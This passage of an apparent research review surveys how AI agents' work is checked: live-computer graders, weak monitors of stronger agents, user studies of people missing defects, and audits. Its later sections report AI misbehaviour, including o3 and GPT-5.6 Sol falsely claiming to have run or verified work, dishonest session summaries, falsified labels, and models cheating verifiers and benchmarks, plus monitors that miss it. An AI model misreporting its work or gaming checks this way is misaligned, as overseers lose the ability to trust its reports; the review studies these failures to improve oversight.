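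| Without any access to the live computer | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Best trajectory reader | 78.1 | 78.9 |

With access to the live computer, VAGEN beat the best grader that only read trajectories by about 5 points for one agent and 6 for the other. Without that access, it was hardly better. The underlying model stayed the same, so nearly all of the advantage came from inspecting the computer. VAGEN also relied on the record of the run, and lost 2 to 3 points when it could not open earlier screenshots.

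The same study trained UI-TARS on about 6,000 synthetic tasks, using different graders' verdicts as the reward. The agent's success rate on the desktop benchmark rose from 22.4 to 34.3 percent with VAGEN and to 30.5 percent with the next-best grader, which has a second agent probe the computer. That difference is about 14 of the 361 tasks and could partly be chance. Every grader improved the agent, and those that read many screenshots improved it more than those that received only the last one.

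In these experiments, a stronger model supervised a weaker one, except when Sonnet graded its own runs and the grader and agent were equally capable. As an agent, Sonnet completed 55.9 percent of the desktop tasks, while UI-TARS completed 22.4 percent before training. The study also reports no results for an agent trained on correct verdicts, which would provide the strong ceiling needed to calculate PGR.

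Cui and colleagues also derive what a better grader is worth when an agent attempts a task many times and submits an attempt that the grader approved. Let p be the agent's success rate on a single attempt and a the grader's accuracy. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that the submitted attempt is correct approaches

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

If the agent succeeds 30 percent of the time, the formula gives 70 percent with the best trajectory reader's accuracy on Sonnet's runs (84.7 percent) and 85 percent with VAGEN's (92.9 percent). An 8-point improvement in grading accuracy therefore raises the formula's result by about 15 points.

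The derivation assumes that the grader is equally accurate on successes and failures and that its mistakes are independent, so it doesn't apply to a grader with a blind spot.

A grader that operates the computer can also destroy evidence. It might save a file the agent never saved, or close a program that should stay running. Cui and colleagues found that VAGEN rarely changed anything important, but they recommend running it in an isolated environment with limited permissions. Restoring a copy of the computer for each inspection is safer but slow.

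Tools can make a grader more capable as well as let it inspect more. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check written solutions to math problems. The model follows the argument from the premises to the answer, then works back from the answer to the conditions in the problem, and it can run Python to check calculations. When it chose the best of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a standard test, the chosen answer was correct 79.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the same model without this method.

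The grader could already read the entire solution, so Python revealed nothing that the solver had hidden. The method performed much better than the original model even without Python, and with Python the grader averaged only 1.6 tool calls per solution, though it used more than three times as much text as the original model. The solver was also not a strong student, since it initially got fewer than half of the MATH500 problems right in a related test where it revised its work.

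### A small model that watches a stronger agent

*LEASH*, by a different Wang and colleagues, does use a checker that is weaker than the agent. A small model starts each desktop task and hands it to Claude Opus 5 if failure seems likely. The small model then watches Opus work and can make it reconsider. The researchers train neither model, so Opus does not learn from the small model. *LEASH* instead recovers performance by deciding when to use Opus.

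To make that decision, the system compares the small model's internal activations with those from its earlier attempts at 99 other tasks. The uncertainty score is

u = d²(successes) − d²(failures)

where each d is the distance from the current activations to the average for past successes or failures, adjusted for how much activations normally vary. A high score means that the situation resembles past failures. The system checks the score before the small model begins and after each of its actions, and Opus takes over for the rest of the task as soon as a score exceeds its threshold.

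Wang and colleagues tested four small models on 262 tasks. The percentages of the gap recovered use Burns and colleagues' formula, with Opus's score when working alone as the ceiling. Random handover chose tasks by chance and gave Opus almost exactly the same share of them as *LEASH* did.

| Small model | Success alone | Success, random handover | Success, *LEASH* | Gap recovered, random | Gap recovered, *LEASH* |
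|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 58% | 81% |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0 | 55.4 | 66.0 | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9 | 63.3 | 69.9 | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 69% | 102% |

Opus alone completed 72.9 percent of the tasks. With help from Opus, the last small model completed more, at 19 percent lower cost. One likely reason is that *LEASH* also uses Opus as a manager, which divides each task into subgoals and checks progress from screenshots. Opus had no manager when it worked alone, so 72.9 percent is a somewhat low ceiling.

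After a handover, the small model receives the current screenshot and Opus's earlier actions every third step and proposes an action of its own. The system calculates a new uncertainty score from the activations behind this proposal, but doesn't carry out the action or show it to Opus. If the score is in the top 10 percent of scores from the earlier tasks, the system cancels Opus's next action and asks Opus to think again with more effort. It can do this up to six times per task.

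With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, adding the observer raised the success rate from 67.9 to 73.7 percent, or from 178 tasks to 193. Most of this gain cannot have come from the observer's interventions. The percentages that Wang and colleagues report for different groups of tasks correspond to these counts:

| Tasks | Number | Successes without observer | Successes with observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus took over, observer intervened | 31 | 15 | 20 |
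| Opus took over, observer never intervened | 137 | 95 | 102 |
| Small model kept the task | 94 | 68 | 71 |

Only 5 of the 15 additional successes came from tasks on which the observer did anything. On the 131 tasks that Opus took over in both conditions, it succeeded on 91 with the observer and 89 without. The researchers acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of the checking layer. They could do so by interrupting Opus equally often at random moments, which would show whether the observer chooses the right moments or Opus just benefits from thinking longer.

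The uncertainty score is also a rough guide. It scored 0.61 and 0.58 at separating successful from unsuccessful stretches of work by two of the small models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The observer sees the screen and Opus's actions, but its score reflects how much trouble the small model would expect to have at that point, not whether Opus's action is correct. The score would probably stay low if Opus confidently made a mistake in a situation that the small model found easy, or if Opus's action changed something that never appeared on the screen.

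### When checking is easier than doing

Cui and colleagues argue that many computer tasks are easier to check than to complete. An agent that buys a book has to find it, place an order and pay, but a grader only has to open the order page. As evidence, they compare Sonnet's success rate as an agent, 55.9 percent, with its accuracy as a grader, 83.1 percent.

These two figures are not comparable because a grader that approved every run without looking would also be right 55.9 percent of the time by the same test scripts, while an agent that did nothing would complete almost no tasks. The number of steps is more informative. Sonnet needed an average of 17.4 steps to check a run and 28.5 to carry one out. It also rejected almost nine in ten of its own failed runs, so recognizing a failure took less ability than avoiding it.

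This advantage depends on the grader being able to look up the task's result. The sales director's question has no result to look up, so a grader would have to analyze the orders again and could make the same mistake as the agent.

Side effects are also harder to check than results. The order page doesn't show whether the agent deleted a file along the way, and even a grader with an earlier copy of the computer would have to tell harmful changes from ordinary ones.

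The difference in what a grader can check is even greater in research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can check a formal mathematical proof step by step, however hard the proof was to find. Most research claims can't be checked this way. Of the 24 automated research systems the paper surveyed, 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Even a highly skilled grader would struggle to check results from the systems that released neither.

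## Sandwiching and user studies with people who direct agents

Language models grade agents better when they can inspect more of the work. People may not, because they get tired, skim and trust what looks familiar. The experiment closest to sandwiching with agents helps people state their request but does not cover how they check the result. Several user studies do examine how people check an agent's work.

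### Sandwiching before the work begins

People who ask an agent to build a website may struggle to say exactly what they want, and later struggle to judge the code. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to the first problem in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. In their experiment, a strong model writes a product requirements document, which lists what the website should do, before anyone writes code. The weak supervisor is a user who knows what they want but lacks technical knowledge.

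1. The researchers collected the components of real websites and public information about them. Language models turned this material into a requirements document for each site, which stands for what the user wants. The main test used 37 such cases.
2. Each case begins with a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
3. A question-asking agent breaks the request into a tree. Its five main branches are the product overview, core functions, general requirements such as speed, business rules and the design of the user's experience. Each branch divides into small topics.
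4. For each topic, the agent asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
5. After each topic, the agent summarizes the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. When no topics remain, the strong model writes the document.

In the main test, the language model DeepSeek-R1 played the user, with the target document in its instructions. Claude and GPT-5 were unsuitable because they could not play someone who doesn't know or doesn't care. Human annotators agreed with one another on 72 percent of 272 test questions, and DeepSeek-R1 matched their agreed answers 68 percent of the time.

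In place of an expert, another model compared the finished document with a list of requirements drawn from the target and scored it by the share of requirements it met. Three models gave the same verdicts 87 to 90 percent of the time, and human annotators found only 0.5 percent of the listed requirements unreasonable. Neither check shows whether an expert would have given the same scores.

Zhou and colleagues compared the question tree with a free conversation between user and model, and with coding tools that received only the short request and asked no questions.

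| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Question tree | Gain over coding tool | Gain over free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 | 39% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 | 19% | 54% |

The paper's headline gain of 54 percent is Gemini's improvement over free conversation, which produced the lowest score in the table. Free conversation is a weak baseline because it did worse than asking nothing with two of the three models. The gain over Gemini CLI is about 19 percent.

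The overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the scores for the five parts of the document. For six of the nine results, a plain average of the part scores is within about 0.01 of the overall score. For Gemini, however, the average is 0.403 for free conversation and 0.528 for the question tree, a gain of 31 percent. Some of the difference may arise because the overall score counts every requirement equally, which gives longer parts more weight.

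The improvement carried over to finished websites. Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents and judged the sites against the same requirements. Sites based on the question tree scored 0.656, and sites based on documents written without questions scored 0.338. Human judges also rated the question tree's sites higher, and gave the sites built without questions 0.453. They scored only the sites that could be put online. Both sets of scores measure only whether a site has the features the user wanted.

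One real non-expert also used the system on ten cases with GPT-5. The documents matched the targets better as this person answered more questions. The check didn't compare the system with free conversation, and a single participant isn't enough to measure how much users differ.

According to the paper, non-experts can produce "expert-level" documents this way, but the best documents still missed a third of the requirements. No expert supervised the model for comparison, so we can't calculate how much of the gap the non-experts closed.

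The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask the questions, rewarding it when the simulated user answered "don't care" less often. With GPT-5 writing the documents, the average score rose from 0.616 to 0.629. It reached 0.659 when the reward also included a model's comparison with the target document. Feedback from a weak supervisor alone therefore helped slightly, on a task where the supervisor saw all the questions it was judging. The agent could still exploit the "don't care" reward by avoiding topics that bore the user but matter to the website.

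The experiment tests a way to help people state a request before work begins. If the sales director had answered such questions, the agent might have learned that she wanted every web order counted and no changes to live data. But answering them would not have helped her discover afterwards that the agent had read only the old table and overwritten the sales records.

### Programmers who miss defects in code they can read

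Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people check an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python knowledge each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read the full task description and the agent's code, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

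The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks despite a planted mistake, which the researchers call a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find this mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the total wasn't zero.

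Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The researchers traced how far the checking went in each case.

| How far the participant's checking went | Cases | Defect fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the required automatic checks | 6 | No |
| General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No |
| A test of a relevant requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 | No |
| A test that exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 | No |
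| The participant recognized the defect but didn't repair it | 4 | No |
| A targeted check, followed by a repair | 26 | Yes |
| Repair by another route, such as reading and editing the code | 2 | Yes |

Participants nearly always did some checking of their own, but in 34 of the 43 failures they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code, or had it write tests and then ran them without working out what the tests didn't cover.

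On 79 percent of the tasks where a silent defect remained, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

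The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced programmers. This is the closest the study comes to comparing non-experts with experts on the same agent's work, but the comparison is rough because participants rated their own skill and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

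The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after they had seen the results of their first three solutions. More of their checks tested the right requirement, and they understood the results of those checks better. They did not check more often, and their confidence hardly changed. Feedback may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also explain the improvement.

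An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect needs a larger test.

The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75 percent of the billing defects but only 8 percent of those in a scheduling task, where the code merged back-to-back classes. The tasks were also short, with one function to inspect. A real agent's changes may span many files, which would make the right test harder to find.

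### People who check a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web agent's work, with twelve participants in each. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Users can also watch the browser live, take control of it or change the plan.

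In one study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to list tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and 10 of 12 to compare the costs of aquarium passes and daily tickets.

The agent's most common mistake in the aquarium task was to estimate the youth ticket price when it couldn't find it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart, according to the log. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

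Another study tested whether a shorter display would help. Participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries, with the full record always available beside it. Each summary came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary shown to participants | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
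| Written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants did best with the list, but each summary had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier questions. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a summary of sensible steps can hide a mistake in carrying out one of them. Participants did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which focused most on the process.

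The summaries also shared a weakness with the report-only view. The researchers deliberately based the summaries on the agent's record, so if the record falsely claimed that the agent had met a requirement, they marked it as met. To catch such an error, a participant had to check a screenshot or the original page.

The final study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. It reduced the time participants took to find errors by 0.65 standard deviations but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent with the new interface. These figures are imprecise because the study had twelve participants, but a clearer display evidently can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

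Even for an expert, a reasonable process may be poor evidence of a good outcome. In *BIABench* (2026), an expert reviewed 20 runs in which agents had analyzed biological images. The expert's scores for the agents' process were almost uncorrelated with the scores for the outcome (−0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), though 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The expert also could not repeat the analysis, because the researchers left out the original images, whose files were too large.

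### What experienced developers inspect and skip

Participants in laboratory studies have little reason to care about the result. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs, most of them daily (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. Zhou and colleagues' question tree automates part of this work, though for people who know much less about software.

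Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Small jobs finished quickly, so it was easier to wait for the result. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents work almost unsupervised on prototypes.

Reviewing an agent's code was hard because the developers hadn't written it and there was a lot of it. After every correction, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else. They relied on four shortcuts:

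- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and parts of the code for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used a library or programming language they didn't know.

The silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues show how passing tests can mislead. The shortcut for unfamiliar work is the most worrying for sandwiching, because people check least where the agent knows more than they do. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before. He had read every line and thought they "looked legit", but he may not have had the skill to spot defects. Another developer gave two agents the same job and felt safer when they agreed, although both could have made the same mistake.

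Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews did not measure how many errors they missed. The shortcuts may have worked well enough for the small tasks these developers assigned, but a glance at the result shows less of what the agent did when the task is longer.

### Experts as the standard

A sandwiching experiment also needs experts whose judgments are reliable enough to serve as the standard, and their ratings of open-ended work may not be. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts scored research plans that agents had written with or without an added set of skills. The difference in scores between the two groups of plans was smaller than the average disagreement between experts who rated the same plan. The study suggests that vague rating criteria, too little rater training or plans of very similar quality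 could explain this.

Coding tasks with a known defect avoid the problem because the researchers know the right verdict. Two experienced analysts reviewing the sales agent's report might disagree about whether a competitor's prices explained the fall in sales. They would be more likely to agree that the agent had read the wrong table, provided they could see the query.

### Evidence that people could have found

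In these studies, people usually failed to look for the right evidence, and sometimes they misunderstood it. Participants in "Looks Fine to Me" had the faulty code in front of them, and in the pizza order, the cart was visible in the browser. The main facts they couldn't see were ones the web agent had failed to find, such as the youth ticket price, and even then the record showed that the agent had made an estimate.

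Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar problem with text. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to a chat model. Anyone who always accepted the model's direct answers would have scored 75 percent. By contrast, Bowman and colleagues had found that people with a model did better than either alone.

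Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed Bowman's data and suggested a reason for the different result. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered for themselves when they knew the subject and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. People who do this can beat the model without being able to find its mistakes, but their advantage shrinks as models learn what those people know. The pattern is not conclusive, since harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

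In a second experiment, participants could search the web to check long answers from GPT-4, but many did not use this independent evidence to correct the model. They became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Half of the participants also had guidance from GPT-4 on what to investigate, but they did no better overall than the rest.

The researchers gave everyone access to the evidence, so most failures had to come from not finding or not understanding it. These results therefore do not mean that hidden tool calls matter less than a supervisor's skill. A direct comparison would show one group the agent's full record and another only its report, with everything else the same.

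*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) comes close to that comparison. Its 16 participants used one agent whose actions they could trace and steer, and another that changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarized what it had done. Participants could neither trace nor steer the second agent's actions, so a difference between the two could come from losing either ability. They could also still open the changed spreadsheet, which a supervisor with the report-only view cannot do. In a questionnaire, 69 percent of the participants said they double-check an AI system's calculations by hand.

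Access to the work still matters to people who know what to test. The participants who fixed 26 silent defects with a targeted check had to run the code, which they couldn't have done if they had received only a message saying that it had passed the automatic checks. Beginners would have lost less without access, because they rarely found the defects even when they had full access.

The sales director would probably need advice as well as access to the full trajectory. With the trajectory alone, she might find the missing web orders only if she thought to compare the agent's figures for late August with another source, such as the company's card payments. An adviser could suggest that comparison without knowing about the new table.

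## Audits and incident reports: when the record differs from the work

A supervisor who reads only an agent's report would miss little if agents always described their work fully and truthfully. How much the supervisor misses by not seeing the work depends partly on how often the report, or the score a program gives the agent, misstates what the agent did. Audits and developers' safety tests provide some figures, but these leave out honest mistakes such as the sales agent's choice of table, which an agent can't report because it hasn't noticed them.

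### False accounts of tool use

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Transluce, April 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly told users it had run code, though it had no way to do so in these tests. In one conversation, it claimed to have run a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users challenged such claims, it often defended them with more invented details. Someone who read only the answer could judge only whether the claim sounded plausible, but an action log would have exposed it because the log would have contained no code.

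Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards correct final answers may not reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. OpenAI's software removed o3's earlier reasoning as a conversation went on, so the model may have made up an explanation when users asked how it had reached an answer. These were hypotheses, since Transluce could observe the model's answers but not its training. Transluce also searched specifically for such conversations, so its cases don't show how often ordinary users had them.

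By 2026, developers were reporting rates for similar behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, describes a test in which models were given tasks that would normally require a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. It also describes a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, in which the models labeled data for a simulated research project. Anthropic had its models summarize coding sessions that contained failures a user would probably miss. The table takes Anthropic's results from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that went through the company's system card.

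| Test | What counted as a failure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable search tool | The final message didn't admit that the tool was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% |
| Data labeling | The model falsified labels | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% (36 of 100 runs) | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% (17 of 10,000 runs) |
| Coding summary | The summary was dishonest | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |

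None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI ran the search test without the standard instructions that discourage deception. Apollo considers its low rate for Astra weak evidence, partly because in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did, the model mentioned that it was being evaluated. In Anthropic's test, the model describes a session written in advance, which may be easier to describe honestly than its own failures. Newer models also aren't always more honest. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when instructed to.

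OpenAI tested conditions closer to ordinary use by replaying its employees' coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Sol and Astra each write a new final turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged 0.135 percent of Sol's turns and 0.063 percent of Astra's for serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without asking, and 19.46 percent of Sol's and 13.62 percent of Astra's for minor misbehavior, which includes claiming more success than the agent had. These rates cover every kind of misbehavior the monitor looks for, so the rates for false reports alone must be lower.

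The monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehavior, so some of the drop in flags could come from the monitor missing misbehavior rather than from better conduct. That explanation doesn't apply to the search test, where the failure was visible in the final message.

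A model's reasoning and its report can differ in either direction. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, the model sometimes planned in its reasoning to be open about the problem, then presented unchecked work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases. The news site Forkast describes the reverse, with Sol often leaving cheating out of its summaries for users even though it called the same conduct cheating in its reasoning.

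One incident from OpenAI's internal use resembles the sales director's problem. GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although, according to OpenAI's monitor, it knew this was false. When challenged, it found that the script had inserted the expected result. A reader could have discovered the problem by opening and understanding the script, but would have had no reason to doubt the equation from the draft alone.

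OpenAI suspects that this behavior comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort. It saw stronger effects when instructions emphasized persistence, which supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. Training that rewards reports for looking complete could also produce false claims, as in the deceptive inflation Lang and colleagues describe, but the incident doesn't show that it did.

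Compared with the previous model, GPT-5.5, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30 percent less often in simulated ChatGPT conversations, but in simulated coding work it more often took actions that users would strongly object to. The two comparisons count different behaviors, but they are a reason not to assume that better conduct in chat carries over when the same model works as an agent.

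The newest models' low rates also depend on what their developers could see. OpenAI penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions during training and monitors full trajectories, including the chain of thought. A model trained only on the approval of people who read its reports would not receive the same correction, so Astra's 1.6 percent is a poor guide to how such a model would behave.

### Tasks that an agent can pass without doing them

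A program that tests the outcome doesn't rely on the agent's report, but an agent may still pass the test without doing the task. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, looked for this weakness in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents use a computer's command line.

Researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tasks without solving them. The models could not read the code of the verifier, the program that decides whether an agent completed its task. Another language model then judged whether each passing run was cheating or a genuine solution, and classified 3,632 of 4,848 as cheating. The cheating runs came from 409 tasks, 22 percent of the total. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark for leading models, the models could cheat on 47 of 89 tasks.

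The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed case by hand and found no mistakes, so the judge probably rarely flagged genuine work as cheating. That check could not reveal cheating that the judge had missed. Stronger models or more attempts would probably also expose weaknesses in more tasks.

The 22 percent is the share of tasks with a weakness that these models could find when asked to. It doesn't measure how often an agent would cheat when simply asked to do the task. But an agent in reinforcement learning earns a reward whenever it passes, so cheating that is rare at first may become common, like the hidden failures in Lang and colleagues' NumPy example.

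### Weaker models that repair verifiers for stronger ones

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether weaker models could repair verifiers before they were used on stronger models. The weak model improves the test that the strong model has to pass, and nobody trains the strong model. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the weak model instead labels the data used to train the strong one.

1. The system moves the verifier to a separate computing environment and copies over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce.
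2. GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable relative of Sol, reads the verifier's code and tries to pass the task without doing it.
3. If it succeeds, a second copy of Luna proposes a repair.
4. The system accepts the repair only if a review finds that the task's requirements haven't changed, known good solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task.
5. The search starts again with the repaired verifier, for up to 15 rounds.

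Three stronger models then made three attempts at each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks under each condition. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after the repairs.

| Model | Cheating without hints | Cheating after reading the verifier | Trying to do the task properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 92.5 |
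| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 79.1 |

The repairs stopped most cheating by models that couldn't read the verifier, but when Opus 5 could read it, nearly two thirds of its attempts to cheat still succeeded. Without hints, Opus 5's success rate fell by 57.8 points, 39.8 of them from moving the verifier. When the model could read the verifier, its success rate fell by 36.2 points. Moving the verifier accounted for only 3.2 of those points, and the rounds of repair accounted for the other 33, more than half of them in the first two rounds.

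The lower figures may understate cheating during training. An agent in training normally can't read its verifier, but it receives a score after every attempt, and many scores can reveal a good deal about a test. Anthropic's research agents worked out hidden answers this way. Repeated attempts also give an agent more chances to cheat, even if it learns nothing from the scores. In three tries, Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once on 17.6 percent of the repaired tasks without hints and on 71.6 percent after reading the verifier.

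Luna, the weaker model, did well partly because access to the verifier's code made up for some of its lack of skill. When the researchers hid the code from Luna during the search, its repairs barely hindered Opus 5, which could read the code and still succeeded in 91.2 percent of attempts. A supervisor who sees only the agent's report is in the opposite position, because the agent has information about its actions that the supervisor lacks.

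A stricter verifier can also reject good work. Without the checks on each repair, Opus 5 cheated successfully in 57.5 percent of attempts after reading the verifier, less often than with the checks. But its success rate fell to 71.2 percent when it tried to do the tasks properly. Training with such a verifier would penalize a student for correct solutions.

The repairs also reduced cheating on two other benchmarks. On SETA, a set of automatically generated computer tasks, the share of attempts in which Opus 5 cheated successfully without hints fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent. On KernelBench, where models write faster programs for graphics chips, it fell from 93.1 percent to zero. The slightly stronger GPT-5.6 Terra made the KernelBench repairs. After reading the verifiers, Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 74.2 percent of attempts on SETA and 81.1 percent on KernelBench. GPT-5.6 Sol judged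 which attempts were cheating in all these tests, including its own attempts, so some of Sol's results may be less reliable.

The method is cheap, at about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task for the model calls the researchers recorded. Its main limitation for supervising more capable agents is that it needs tasks with known good solutions. Luna was worse than Opus 5 at cheating, but the experiment included only tasks that Luna could solve when given a reference solution. The method also needs an existing verifier to repair, and there is none for the sales director's question.

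### One model, three estimates of its ability

When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated without being asked to. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

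| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several long tasks that would have been very useful for measuring Sol's limits. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. Counting cheating as success would make Sol look far more capable than either, if their scores stayed the same.

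METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

The same scoring choice affects the strong ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks. The weak agent completes 30 honestly and fails the rest. The strong student completes 45 honestly. The ceiling model completes 60 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 20. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR) if the student never cheats, and if it cheats on 25 of the other 55 tasks.

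| How cheating counts | PGR, honest student | PGR, student that also cheats |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| As success | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Both students complete the same 45 tasks honestly. If cheating counts as success, the ceiling is too high, so the honest student looks worse than it should. The student that cheats looks better than it should because its score rises even more than the ceiling does. Researchers can't assume that the errors in the student's score and the ceiling will cancel out, because the two models are trained differently and a student whose supervisor approved cheating may cheat more.

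Counting cheating as failure avoids this problem but may set the ceiling too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. If the ceiling model could have completed 10 of its 20 cheated tasks honestly, the ceiling would be 70 and the honest student's PGR would be 15/40, or about 0.38. METR also believes that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the measured ceiling could change even if the model's ability did not. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

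### Prompted cheating and ordinary use

Models cheat much less often when nobody asks them to, although the rates are hard to compare. The Decoder reported that METR found cheating in about 1 to 2 percent of test cases when it tested o3 in 2025. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or gain improper access to a service in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored.

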